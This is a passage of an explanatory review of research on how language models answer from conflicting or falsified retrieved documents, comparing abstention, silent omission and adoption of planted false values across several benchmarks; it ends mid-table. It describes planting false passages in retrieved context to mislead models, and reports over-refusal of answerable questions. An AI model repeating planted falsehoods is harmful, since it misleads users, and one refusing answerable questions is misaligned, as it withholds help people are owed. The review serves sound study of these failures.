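# Abstention, omission and adoption of false information when language models answer from conflicting sources

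## What can go wrong when a model answers from conflicting documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches documents or passages, called the retrieved context, and a language model answers a question with them in its prompt. Training a large model takes months, and some of its facts go out of date in the meantime, whereas a RAG system can use new facts from its documents without retraining, as Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues point out in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024). ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity all search the web in this way.

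Some of the documents a model answers from are wrong. In 2024 Google's AI summaries advised people to put glue on their pizza. *ClashEval*, by Wu, Wu and Zou, says this was presumably because the search step had picked up an erroneous or satirical page. A model given a false document may repeat the falsehood, decline to answer, or leave the disputed fact out of its answer without saying so. These failures may not have the same cause, and a defence against one may not help with the others.

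An invented example helps distinguish these failures. A user asks what a shop in a certain state must pay its hourly staff, and the search step returns two documents. One is the state labour department's official record, which gives a minimum wage of $14.20 an hour and the rules on overtime. The other is an altered web page that gives $11.75, the planted false value. The official record is the authoritative source, meaning the document that should prevail in a conflict, either because the task's rules give it priority or because it is more reliable.

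### Three kinds of conflict

A model also has its own knowledge, meaning whatever it can answer without any documents. Papers call this parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numerical weights set during training. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a survey whose terms most later work has adopted, distinguishes three places where a disagreement can arise.

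In a conflict of context against memory, a retrieved document disagrees with what the model learned in training. For example, a model trained last year may have learned that the minimum wage is $13.50, while the record now gives $14.20. In a conflict of context against context, two retrieved documents disagree with each other, as the record and the altered page do. In a conflict of memory against memory, the model's own knowledge is inconsistent. For example, it answers $13.50 when asked about "the minimum wage" but $12.90 when asked about "the lowest legal hourly pay", perhaps because its training data contained both figures. Researchers have studied this kind least, and *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) lists only two notable earlier studies of it.

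Real cases often involve more than one kind of conflict. If the search step returns only the altered page, the planted figure conflicts with whatever the model remembers. If it also returns the official record, the figure conflicts with another document as well. Xu and colleagues name misinformation as a cause of both kinds. Such conflicts also occur without deliberate attacks. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) cites a 2024 study in which Google searches for unambiguous factual questions returned conflicting evidence 25% of the time.

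The scheme shows where a disagreement lies but not which source is right, and a reply can't be called a failure until someone has said which source is authoritative. Xu and colleagues note that the document is correct when the model's memory is out of date, and wrong when somebody has planted misinformation. Defences that ignore this difference work against each other. A model trained to stick to its documents will give $14.20 instead of the stale $13.50, but it will also give $11.75 when the altered page is all it has. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze object that much of the earlier work assumed the model should always follow the passage, when the right choice depends on the task.

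### The possible replies

With the official record as the authority, replies to the wage question fall into the following groups.

| Outcome | What the model does | Sample reply |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Gives the authoritative source's value | "The shop must pay at least $14.20 an hour." |
| Abstention | Openly declines to answer, or says that the evidence does not settle the question | "I can't determine the current minimum wage from these sources." |
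| Omission | Answers, but leaves out, without saying so, a fact that the authoritative source supplies | "The shop must pay at least the state minimum wage, and overtime after 40 hours a week." |
| Adoption | States the planted false value as true | "The shop must pay at least $11.75 an hour." |
| Other error | Gives a wrong answer that matches neither source | "The shop must pay at least $12.50 an hour." |
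| Both figures | Reports the conflict | "The labour department lists $14.20 an hour; another page gives $11.75." |

Papers also describe adoption as "following" or "echoing" the false value, or as "lure selection".

The line between abstaining and answering is not sharp. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention, defines it as refusing to answer a query, but also treats it as a spectrum with partial cases, such as a statement of ignorance followed by a guess. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) uses an automatic grader that counts a reply as abstention if it expresses high uncertainty or a lack of knowledge, or points out a problem with the question. The paper treats such replies as desirable when a question has no answer or cannot be answered directly.

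Abstention is correct when the model has no usable evidence. If the search step returns only pages about a neighbouring state, and the model has no reliable knowledge of its own, "I can't determine the current minimum wage" is the best available reply. The same reply is a failure if the prompt contains the official record. A count of abstentions is therefore of little use unless we also know what evidence the model had.

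A sufficiency check tests whether the context contains enough to produce an answer, while a validity check tests whether what the context says is true or properly supported. The altered page on its own passes the first check and fails the second, because it gives a clear but false answer. A model that abstains only when its documents lack an answer would not abstain here.

A reply that gives both figures is harder to classify. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, say that a model should ideally notice the conflict, pinpoint it, and offer distinct answers so that users can decide for themselves. *Know Your Limits* counts giving several perspectives with no stated preference as a form of abstention. Both positions are reasonable when the sources have equal standing, but the sources in the wage case do not. A reply that gives both figures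 and says that the labour department's is in force is correct, and more informative than that figure alone. A reply that gives both without saying which is in force includes the true figure but leaves open a question that the evidence settles. By the definition in the table, this is closest to abstention, though a careful study would count it separately. How often a model gives both answers correctly also depends heavily on the prompt. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for one answer from a passage and another from its own knowledge, it got both right 3% of the time with a plain prompt and 57% of the time with their best one.

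Papers use "omission" in two senses. In the first, the researcher removes a fact from the model's input, such as the wage from the official record, and abstention may well be the right response. In the second, the record is intact but the model leaves the fact out of its answer. Only the second is a failure of the model, and "omission" has only that meaning from here on. Unlike abstention, an omission doesn't tell the reader that anything is missing. Someone who reads "I can't determine the current minimum wage" knows to look elsewhere, but a reader of the sample omission in the table would see no false statement and no sign that a figure was available.

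### One threshold for answering

The simplest account of when a model should abstain treats the matter as a bet. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p)L,

which is greater than 0 exactly when

p > L/(1 + L).

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and to 90% with a penalty of 9. With no penalty, guessing can only raise its expected score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most benchmarks don't penalise wrong answers and so reward models for bluffing. They choose a threshold t and set the penalty at t/(1 − t), which is the same rule. (Their text gives the penalty for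 t = 0.75 as 2, but the formula yields 3.) Jiang (2026), in *Answer or Abstain*, connects the idea to the reject option that Chow analysed in 1970, and *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) also derives the formula for agents that query medical databases.

Suppose the model assigns probability q to the true figure, $14.20, and the remainder to the false one, $11.75. With a penalty of 1, it gives whichever figure is more likely, so it adopts the false one when q is below 0.5. With a penalty of 3, it gives the true figure when q is above 0.75, adopts the false one when q is below 0.25, and abstains in between. With a penalty of 9, it abstains when q is between 0.1 and 0.9. Raising the penalty therefore replaces some correct answers, as well as some false ones, with abstentions. If models really worked like this, a defence that only raised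 the confidence required to answer would reduce adoption by increasing abstention.

Raising the penalty for wrong answers does not always stop a model from adopting false information. If the altered page is so persuasive that the model's estimate of the probability that the page is wrong, q, falls to 0.05, the model adopts the false figure as readily at a penalty of 9 as at a penalty of 1. The error is in the model's estimate of which source is right, and no plausible amount of caution will correct it.

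The scoring scheme does not account for omission. It allows only answering or abstaining, and a reply that covers overtime but skips the wage does neither. One could extend the scheme to score each fact separately, with 1 for stating it correctly, 0 for leaving it out and −L for getting it wrong. But then silently omitting the wage and admitting that it could not be confirmed would both earn 0, so a model that maximised its score would have no reason to prefer the admission. The scheme would need a separate term, not derived from the threshold, to reward telling the reader what is missing. Kalai and colleagues concede that correct, incorrect and "I don't know" form a "false trichotomy", and they mention omitting details as one way to signal uncertainty, but a silent omission is a poor signal to a reader who does not know that the detail existed.

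Models may also not follow the rule even when it is stated to them. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, put short factual questions, without documents, to 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention but lowered it by less than one percentage point. Moon also gave the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so they had nothing to estimate, and the threshold still barely affected their responses. These models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. Moon reports that four frontier models in later work by Kalai and colleagues did abstain more as the threshold rose, although at 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse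 than they would have by never answering. The formula is therefore best treated as a standard for how models should behave. A high abstention rate is weak evidence that a model is weighing risks, since the wording of the prompt alone can produce one.

### History: experiments from 2021 to 2024

The early experiments used models that are now obsolete. Their designs are more useful today than their percentages, which are not reliable estimates for current systems.

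Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) introduced entity substitution in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They took questions that a model had answered correctly from a passage, replaced the answer throughout the passage with another name, and asked again. For example, they changed a passage on the First World War to say that the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany. They then counted how often the model gave the original answer, the substitute, or something else. A model trained on Google search questions rarely gave the substitute more than half the time, and gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases. A model trained on questions about news articles gave the original answer in up to 75% of cases. The researchers counted "Taiwan" as correct because they wanted models to answer from their documents, whereas a study of planted falsehoods would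 count it as adopting false information. They also noted that a system might use low confidence to abstain on many of these questions, but that this only exchanges wrong answers for no answers.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the swapped passages were unconvincing because they were incoherent. A passage might, for example, call London the capital of the United States and then mention the Washington Monument. They had ChatGPT write a coherent passage supporting the false answer instead, and the models' apparent stubbornness largely disappeared. Among replies that chose one of the two answers, ChatGPT kept its remembered answer in only 4% of cases when all the evidence contradicted it, and GPT-4 in 9%. With one passage supporting each answer, the figures rose to 43% and 65%.

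Those percentages leave out a third option, "Uncertain". Given only irrelevant passages, ChatGPT chose "Uncertain" 72% to 84% of the time. Given two passages that contradicted each other, mixed with irrelevant ones, it did so only 2% to 4% of the time and otherwise picked a side. Llama 2 7B almost never chose "Uncertain" in either condition. With only irrelevant passages, it drew an answer from them more than 90% of the time, and with the two contradictory passages present, it mostly gave its remembered answer.

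Kortukov and colleagues gave models real, accurate documents on questions that the models had previously answered wrongly. The models kept their old answer in no more than about 6% of cases on any of six datasets. In roughly a fifth of cases, they dropped the old answer but still failed to give the right one. The tendency to follow documents is hard to train away because it is useful when the documents are true.

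*ClashEval* tested six models in both situations, using 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and news. When only the document was right, the models followed it 79% to 90% of the time. When only the model's own answer was right, GPT-4o adopted the document's false value in 61% of cases and Claude Opus in 31%. Models were less likely to adopt a false value when it was further from the truth or when their confidence in their own answer was higher. A page giving the minimum wage as $13.90 should therefore be more dangerous than one giving $142. *MillStone* (2025) reports a similar finding from ConflictBank, a collection of 533,000 claims paired with evidence, where plausible conflicts close to a model's own knowledge caused more confusion than blunt factual errors.

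Wu and colleagues sorted each reply as matching the model's prior answer, the document, or neither. When Llama 3's prior answer was right and the document was wrong, 26% of its replies matched neither, but this category doesn't separate any abstentions from other errors. Omission could hardly occur in any of these experiments, because each question asked for a single name, number or verdict, and leaving it out meant not answering at all.

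## Experiments comparing missing evidence with false evidence

Most early experiments gave models no explicit way to decline, so they could not show whether a model that repeats a false document would have abstained if there had been no relevant document. More recent experiments test the same question with the evidence missing and with it falsified. In the wage example, the search step returns only pages about neighbouring states in the first case and the altered page with $11.75 in the second. If abstention depended on a model's general caution, a model that declined in one case would usually decline in the other.

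### The GRAB-RAG benchmark

The fullest comparison comes from Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, who built a benchmark called GRAB-RAG. It uses 500 questions from Natural Questions, which mostly need a single fact, and 500 from HotpotQA, which need facts from two Wikipedia passages. Both datasets mark the passages that hold the evidence, known as gold passages. Each question comes with five passages, in four versions:

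- **Supportive:** gold passages fill all five places, with repeats where a question has only one or two.
- **Degraded:** gold passages fill three places, and distractors fill the other two. A distractor is a passage that the search step ranked highly but that does not contain the answer.
- **Missing:** all five passages are distractors.
- **Misleading:** one gold passage has a plausible wrong answer in place of the true one, and the other four passages are distractors.

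By the benchmark's rules, a model should answer in the supportive and degraded versions and abstain in the other two.

A program made the misleading passages by replacing names with others of the same type, shifting years by 10 to 30, and changing other numbers by 10% to 30%. In one altered passage, Jaime Jarrín takes office as the 14th President of India. In a manual check of 200 swaps, 87% were fluent or only slightly awkward, and the failures included a conflict between the Republic of Indonesia and the Samuel Adams Brewery. The program found an acceptable swap for 202 Natural Questions items and 330 HotpotQA items, and Setiawan compared missing with misleading evidence only on those questions.

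Setiawan tested three small open models without training them further: Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Every reply had to state a decision, "answer" or "abstain", in a fixed format, so no one had to interpret hedged prose. The models worked under five policies:

- **Baseline:** the prompt tells the model to answer using only the context. The reply format still offers "abstain", but nothing says when to use it.
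- **Abstention rule:** the prompt adds that the model should abstain if the context does not contain enough information.
- **Reasoning first:** the model must work through whether the context is sufficient, step by step, before it decides.
- **Memory comparison:** the model also answers with no documents, and the system abstains if the two answers disagree.
- **Contradiction check:** a separate model, trained to judge whether one text supports or contradicts another, compares each passage with the answer that the main model gave from memory. The system abstains if any passage contradicts that answer.

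Under the abstention rule, the models answered the following shares of the same questions.

| Model | Questions | Missing evidence | Misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Natural Questions | 1.0% | 43.1% |
| Phi-4-mini | HotpotQA | 0.0% | 13.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 0.0% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 0.9% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Natural Questions | 0.0% | 71.3% |
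| Qwen2.5 7B | HotpotQA | 0.0% | 19.4% |

The models almost always abstained when given five distractors, but replacing one distractor with an altered gold passage made Llama answer three-quarters of the Natural Questions items. The answer rate was higher with misleading evidence than with missing evidence in all 30 combinations of model, dataset and policy. Even under the baseline prompt, the models answered less than 4% of questions with missing evidence, except for Phi on Natural Questions (26.7%). Under the same prompt, they answered 28% to 83% of questions with misleading evidence.

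However, the abstention rule tells the model to decline if the context lacks *enough information*. A passage naming Jarrín as president does contain an answer, so a model that gives his name is following its instructions. The models also had little knowledge to check the passages against, since they answered only 12% of these questions correctly without documents. A careful person with no knowledge of the subject and only the same five passages would often have repeated the false answer too. The experiment therefore shows that this common instruction gives little protection against false evidence, but not that the models would miss an error if someone asked them to look for one and gave them the means to find it.

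### What the models said when they answered

Setiawan sorted the answers to misleading questions by whether they matched the planted false value (adoptions), the true answer or neither. Of the 2,350 answers across all five policies, 59.6% were adoptions, 36.2% were other errors and 4.3% were correct. Under the abstention rule alone, the shares were 63%, 34% and 3%. The published rates convert to the following shares of all misleading trials under that rule, including those in which the model abstained:

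| Outcome | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | 37.1% | 79.7% |
| Adoption | 43.1% | 10.5% |
| Other error | 18.3% | 8.7% |
| Correct | 1.5% | 1.1% |

About a third of the wrong answers were not classed as adoptions. A study that counted only adoptions would miss these errors, and one that counted every answer as an adoption would overstate adoption by more than half. The false passage seems to have caused most of these other errors, since the same models answered almost no questions when all five passages were distractors. Some of them may be adoptions that the automatic matching missed because it required the full planted name. For example, a reply of "Jarrín" would not have matched "Jaime Jarrín".

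Setiawan counts even correct answers as failures, reasoning that the model should have noticed that its context was unreliable. This has little effect here because so few answers were correct, but in a study of questions that models already know well, it would penalise them for answering correctly. As in the early experiments, the format did not allow omission.

### Two-pass checks and their cost

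The policies differed greatly in how much they reduced answers to misleading questions and in how many useful answers they lost. The table below shows averages over the three models and two datasets. Setiawan measured lost answers by counting how often another policy abstained on questions that each model had answered correctly from supportive passages under the abstention rule.

| Policy | Answered, misleading | Answered, supportive | Good answers lost |
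|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Abstention rule | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% by definition |
| Reasoning first | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Memory comparison | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Contradiction check | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

The zero for the abstention rule is an artefact of the definition. With supportive passages, adding the rule turned 378 answers, 173 of them correct, into abstentions. Asking for reasoning first lowered the average answer rate under misleading evidence only slightly further, by less than four percentage points, and increased abstention on answerable questions, as one would expect if the reasoning was still only about whether the context contained enough information.

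In the memory comparison, the model first answers from the documents under the abstention rule. If it abstains, so does the system. Otherwise, the model answers the same question again without documents. If it declines this time, or gives a confidence below 50 out of 100, the system keeps the answer from the documents. If it answers with higher confidence, the system compares the wording of the two answers and abstains unless they largely agree.

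This comparison catches false documents, but it also rejects true ones. Suppose the model answers from memory that the minimum wage is $13.50, which was last year's figure. If the altered page gives $11.75, the two answers disagree and the system correctly abstains. If the official record gives $14.20, the answers also disagree, and the system rejects the correct figure. The confidence requirement rarely prevents this, because the models reported an average confidence of 91 out of 100 when they answered from memory. The comparison gives no protection when the model has no answer from memory. Phi declined 95% of HotpotQA questions when it had no documents, so the comparison reduced its answer rate on misleading questions only from 13.6% to 13.0%.

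The contradiction check lost fewer good answers but has a similar weakness. If the answer the model remembers happens to match the planted value, the passage supports it and the check accepts the false answer. On Natural Questions, Llama answered 7.4% of misleading questions under this check, all incorrectly.

To find out how many of the lost answers were due to the model's faulty memory, Setiawan reran the contradiction check for Llama on Natural Questions with the true answer in place of the model's own. With supportive passages, lost answers fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, while the answer rate on misleading questions barely changed (7.4% to 6.9%). The method therefore works well when it can compare the passages with a reliable answer, at least if all the passages are good. When the context mixed gold passages with distractors, which were on a related topic but did not contain the answer, the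 check still lost 58.3% of good answers, perhaps because the checking model treated some distractors as contradictions. No real system has the true answer available, and Setiawan presents both checks as diagnostic tools, not as defences ready for use.

### Premises that a model can use

In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) changed the question instead of the documents. The experiment took school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection and added to each question a premise that the problem did not support. A usable premise supplied a number that the model could calculate with, and an inert one did not. In one problem, Jones has 14 items for sale but the text gives no price. When asked for the total in dollars "given that Jones was born in Ohio", a model replied that the problem contained no financial information. When the premise was that Jones sells each item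 for $3, the same model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42, without mentioning that the price was new.

Madiraju also varied whether the premise concerned a person in the problem or someone who did not appear in it, giving a two-by-two design with 150 items in each cell. The four models came from the Gemma and Qwen families and had 2 to 26 billion parameters. The table gives the share of replies that flagged the question as unanswerable.

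| Model | Person in problem: inert | Person in problem: usable | Person not in problem: inert | Person not in problem: usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 85% | 55% | 87% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 67% | 47% | 69% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89% | 74% | 91% | 79% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 91% | 79% | 92% | 84% |

Flagging fell by 8 to 30 percentage points when the premise was usable, and the share of replies that committed to an answer rose by 9 to 37 points. All these differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The drop in flagging was smaller in the larger model of each family but did not disappear. It also persisted when the premise was about someone who had nothing to do with the problem, so the models were not just filling in a plausible detail about a familiar character. The measurements are rough, however, because a program scored the replies by looking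 for set phrases and Madiraju checked only 40 by hand. That check revealed a bias in the original scoring rule, and correcting it made the effect larger.

The main limit of this experiment is that the premise is part of the question. If a person says "given that Jones sells each of them for $3", it is reasonable to work out the total on that assumption, and nobody had told the models to reject what the problem didn't state. Madiraju accepts this and claims only that whether a model checks a premise depends heavily on whether it can use that premise. The paper also uses "validity" in a narrow sense, counting a premise as invalid if the source does not support it, whether or not it is true.

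Some replies are harder to explain as conditional reasoning. When Madiraju used passages from the reading dataset SQuAD, models sometimes attributed the invented premise to the passage, with openings such as "The passage states". Accepting an assumption for the sake of argument gives no reason to attribute it to the passage.

A separate test on Gemma 4 E2B avoids this difficulty. Madiraju took a chain of working for a mathematics problem and either deleted one intermediate value or replaced it with a wrong one that the model could have checked against the problem. When the change came early in the working, the model reached the correct final answer 42% of the time after a deletion and 19% after a corruption. The figures were 78% and 23% for a change in the middle, and 98% and 35% for a late one. The model flagged the wrong value only 34% of the time. The false value conflicts with information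 in the prompt, so building on it is plainly a mistake. However, the test covers only one very small model, and larger ones may check their arithmetic more often.

### Do models check sufficiency but not validity?

Setiawan and Madiraju explain their results in the same way. They hypothesize that a model decides whether to abstain by checking for material it can use to produce an answer, without separately testing whether that material is true or properly supported. The model would therefore abstain when evidence is missing but answer when evidence is false.

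These results do not rule out the single threshold described earlier. A fluent false passage may raise the model's estimate that its answer is right, while a set of distractors lowers it. The model would then be weighing validity, but badly. Both accounts predict the same behaviour in these experiments.

Averaged over all policies, the models in Setiawan's study abstained on 82% of misleading HotpotQA questions but only 52% of misleading Natural Questions items. Setiawan suggests that changing a name in HotpotQA often breaks the link between the two facts needed for the answer, and that the models may notice this. If they notice because the altered passage no longer makes sense, they are crudely checking validity, and the hypothesis is too strong.

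A simpler explanation is that HotpotQA's misleading condition combines false evidence with missing evidence. Suppose a question asks when the director of a certain film was born, and one gold passage names the director while the other gives the date of birth. As Setiawan describes it, the misleading version contains one altered gold passage and four distractors, so the other gold passage is missing. A model that sees a false date of birth but nothing connecting that person with the film can abstain because it lacks the connection, without suspecting the date. The sufficiency hypothesis therefore predicts higher abstention in HotpotQA. Poor swaps are unlikely to explain the gap, as they were only slightly more common in HotpotQA (16% against 10%). Settling the matter would require restoring the unaltered gold passage beside the altered one. If abstention then fell to the level of Natural Questions,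 that would show the missing evidence was responsible.

Other evidence suggests that models don't check sufficiency strictly either. In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) studied passages that are true but too general, such as one that mentions only hyperlipidemia when the question asks which disease lovastatin treats and the answer is familial hyperlipidemia. For each of 130 medical questions, they edited the same page in two ways, either deleting every sentence that named the answer or replacing the name with that of the broader family of diseases. Neither version settles the question, so a strict sufficiency check should lead to abstention on both, but the models abstained 17.4 percentage points less often with the broader name. Telling them to abstain when a page named only a broad category did not solve the problem, nor did using a model with 14 billion parameters. The multiple-choice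 options gave the models specific diseases to guess from, and without the options no model gave the exact answer from a page with the broader name. Still, the result fits better with a looser version of the hypothesis, in which models answer when they find something they can use, whether or not it is enough.

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) found a less clear-cut pattern with Llama 3.1 8B, the model Setiawan used. The experiment altered up to three retrieved passages on 37 distinct questions, and the prompt told the model to reply "Not enough information" if the context did not contain an answer. The model abstained in all 147 runs with three true but irrelevant passages. It also abstained more often as the number of false passages grew.

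| Passages altered | Abstained | Repeated the false value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.3% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 34.8% | 10.8% |
| 2 | 46.0% | 23.5% |
| 3 | 62.9% | 15.2% |

Read simply, the hypothesis implies that three false passages should make a model no more cautious than one. Part of the explanation for the added caution is that many of the alterations only inserted a "never", as in the statement that Barack Obama was never the 44th President. This removes the answer without supplying another, so a sufficiency check would lead the model to abstain. Going by the reported success rates, these edits made up about half of the runs with all three passages altered. They cannot be the whole explanation, because repetition of swapped names also fell, from 38% with two altered passages to 14% with three. The program also could not alter every passage, so the rows contain different mixtures of questions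 and cannot be compared cleanly.

Fasolino's results also make abstention harder to separate from adoption. Of the replies that repeated a false value, 57.6% also declined to commit, typically by quoting the value and then calling the context insufficient. These replies are not adoptions in the sense used here, because they do not state the false value as true, but the reader still sees it.

### Other defects and larger models

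*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 models on a wider range of defects. The researchers took answerable questions and used language models to introduce one of six problems: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, a false premise in the question, the wrong level of detail, or a request for opinion when the context contained only facts. They did this in 176 specific ways, at three levels of severity. At the lowest level, the question remained answerable. At the other two, the tested model was supposed to refuse and give the code for the correct reason.

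Missing information was by far the easiest defect for models to handle. On the single-passage version, the leading models gave the correct refusal for missing information 76% to 98% of the time. GPT-4o scored 98.2% on this defect and less than 52% on every other type. The best score for the wrong level of detail, a defect similar to the problem Rayeed and colleagues studied, was 31.1%.

This result is weaker evidence than it first appears that models detect missing information but few other defects. A refusal counted as correct only if it gave the right reason, and models used "information missing" as a catch-all, which raised their scores for missing information and lowered them for everything else. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the single-passage questions it should have refused, so nearly all of its low scores on other defects came from refusals that gave the wrong reason. It also refused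 62.8% of the questions it should have answered. Models that missed fewer refusals tended to refuse wrongly more often.

The benchmark is more useful for showing how much harder refusal becomes with several documents. The best overall accuracy at refusing for the right reason was 73.0% with one passage (Claude Sonnet 4) and 47.4% with ten (DeepSeek-R1). With ten passages, Amazon's Nova Premier answered more than half of the questions it should have refused. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are not a guide to the best current models. The six defects that Muhamed and colleagues tested do not include a single fluent but false passage, which is the case Setiawan's models handled worst.

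Yang, Ma and Du (2026) tested false documents on larger models in *RAGSTRESS*, but their benchmark does not separate deleted evidence from corrupted evidence. They gave five models 700 multiple-choice questions, with documents altered in four ways. The condition closest to missing evidence is "relevance poisoning". According to the main text, it replaces content with uninformative filler, but according to the appendix, it adds two or three off-topic sentences and keeps the correct answer. The scores fit the appendix, since Llama 3.1 8B got 42% right with no documents and 94% with the "poisoned" ones. The only condition without evidence is one with no documents at all. Models can answer only A, B, C or D, so they cannot abstain, and the reported scores do not separate adoption of false information from other errors.

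The benchmark shows that a false document can be worse than none. The following table gives accuracy with no documents and with documents in which Yang and colleagues replaced the correct answer.

| Model | No documents | False documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 74.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.1% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 83.1% | 29.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 27.2% |

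Every model did worse with the false documents, but the drop ranged from 4 percentage points for Opus to 53 for Qwen. Qwen had scored higher than Opus with no documents, so knowing more did not guarantee resistance to false ones. Opus evidently rejected most of the false documents, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that models never check validity. The models in *ClashEval* likewise resisted false values more often when they were confident in their own answer. The hypothesis therefore describes a common default rather than a limit on what language models can do. This default is strongest in small models and on questions whose answers the models do not know.

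A small experiment by Deswal (2026), in *EviScope*, includes a more recent model and allows it to abstain. Deswal took 40 questions and either removed the supporting passage or kept it and added one that contradicted it. With a plain prompt, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 3.5 Flash all abstained every time the supporting passage was removed. When the passages conflicted, the models were supposed to report the conflict, but Qwen answered anyway in 20% of cases, Llama in 27.5% and Gemini in 5%. Gemini's 5% is two questions, so it did almost as well with contradictory evidence as with missing evidence. However, a model can spot a contradiction by comparing the passages, which is easier than recognising that the only relevant passage is false.

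Deswal also tried a prompt that made the model classify the evidence as sufficient, insufficient or conflicting before it replied. Gemini's results hardly changed. Qwen had abstained every time the support was missing, but with this prompt it abstained only 20% of the time and mostly reported conflicts that did not exist. Llama, by contrast, answered 77.5% of the questions whose passages conflicted.

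## Experiments that put a reliable source beside a false one

In most of the experiments above, no true passage contradicted the false one. But a search for the minimum wage will often return both the official record and the altered page. A model can compare the two and find that the figures conflict, but to choose between them it needs a reason to prefer one, such as its own knowledge, the agreement of other documents, or a sign that one source has more authority.

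### Adding a true passage to a false one

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, wrote 959 multiple-choice questions, about 400 of them on minimum wages in US states. Each question comes with three short passages. When the question asks for Nebraska's minimum wage on January 1, 1997, the passages are as follows:

- **Gold:** the true figure for that date, $4.25.
- **False:** the same sentence with $5.15 in place of $4.25.
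- **Out-of-scope:** a true statement that the wage was $5.15 on January 1, 1998.

The false and out-of-scope passages point to the same wrong answer, but the out-of-scope passage contains no false statements. In other questions, the out-of-scope passage describes a different place, or a different thing with the same name. The model chooses between the right answer, the misleading answer, two other wrong answers and "Insufficient information", which counts as abstention.

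The researchers tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and gave them no advice on how to use the passages. For each model, the results below cover only the questions it answered correctly without a passage, which were 40% to 53% of the set.

| Passages in the prompt | Correct | Misleading answer | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope only | 56.8% | 29.3% | 12.2% |
| False only | 17.9% | 75.4% | 6.4% |
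| Gold and out-of-scope | 98.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Gold and false (average of both orders) | 77.1% | 21.0% | 1.7% |
| Gold first, then false | 95.2% | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| False first, then gold | 58.9% | 38.1% | 2.7% |

Adding the gold passage cut adoption of the false answer from 75.4% to 21.0%, and correct answers rose by slightly more than adoption fell. The models also abstained less often when their passages contradicted each other (1.7%) than when they had only the false one (6.4%), presumably because the gold passage agreed with what they had already learned.

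The models' own knowledge matters here because the gold and false passages are identical except for the answer. Once results are averaged over both passage orders, only that knowledge could favour the gold passage. Models would therefore probably adopt the false answer more often on questions they could not answer by themselves.

Some of the "known" answers were also guesses. Wang and colleagues rearranged the options on a sample of 200 questions and found that only 62% of the correct answers stayed correct in all three arrangements. Given only the false passage, models adopted its answer on 71.1% of the sampled questions they had initially got right, but on 55.3% of those they got right every time. The researchers did not repeat this check with the gold passage present. Adoption also varied widely by subject. On minimum wages, which few models are likely to have memorised by state and year,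 it was at least 98% with the false passage alone and about 35% with the gold passage added. On a set of general questions whose answers depend on location, the figures were 37% and 4%.

The order of the passages had a large effect in all six models. Qwen3 14B adopted the false answer 0.4% of the time when the gold passage came first and 51.5% of the time when the false one did. Larger models did not do better, as the rate with the false passage first was 28.4% for Qwen3 8B and 51.8% for Qwen3 32B. The prompt put the passages after the question, so the first passage was also nearer to the question, and the experiment doesn't show whether being first or being nearer mattered. If the effect carries over to real systems, which usually list passages by rank, a false page at the top of the results would do much more harm than the same page lower down.

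Out-of-scope passages mislead models less when the right passage is also present, but models can still choose a misleading answer from a passage they recognise as out of scope. In a separate request, Wang and colleagues asked the models whether each passage applied to the question. The models rejected the out-of-scope passage only 62% of the time, even though it stated its date or place explicitly. When answering from that passage alone, they chose the misleading answer in 20% of the cases where they rejected the passage in the separate request, compared with 66% of the cases where they accepted it.

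### Telling models to abstain when passages conflict

Wang and colleagues then repeated the test with what they call a context-faithful instruction. They told the models to use only passages that applied to the exact question and not to correct them from outside knowledge. The models were to choose "Insufficient information" if those passages did not settle the answer or contradicted each other in a way the models could not resolve. The table gives each rate under the plain prompt and then under the instruction.

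| Passages in the prompt | Correct | Misleading answer | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold only | 98.7% → 91.3% | 0.6% → 3.1% | 0.2% → 0.8% |
| Out-of-scope only | 56.8% → 7.0% | 29.3% → 15.1% | 12.2% → 77.9% |
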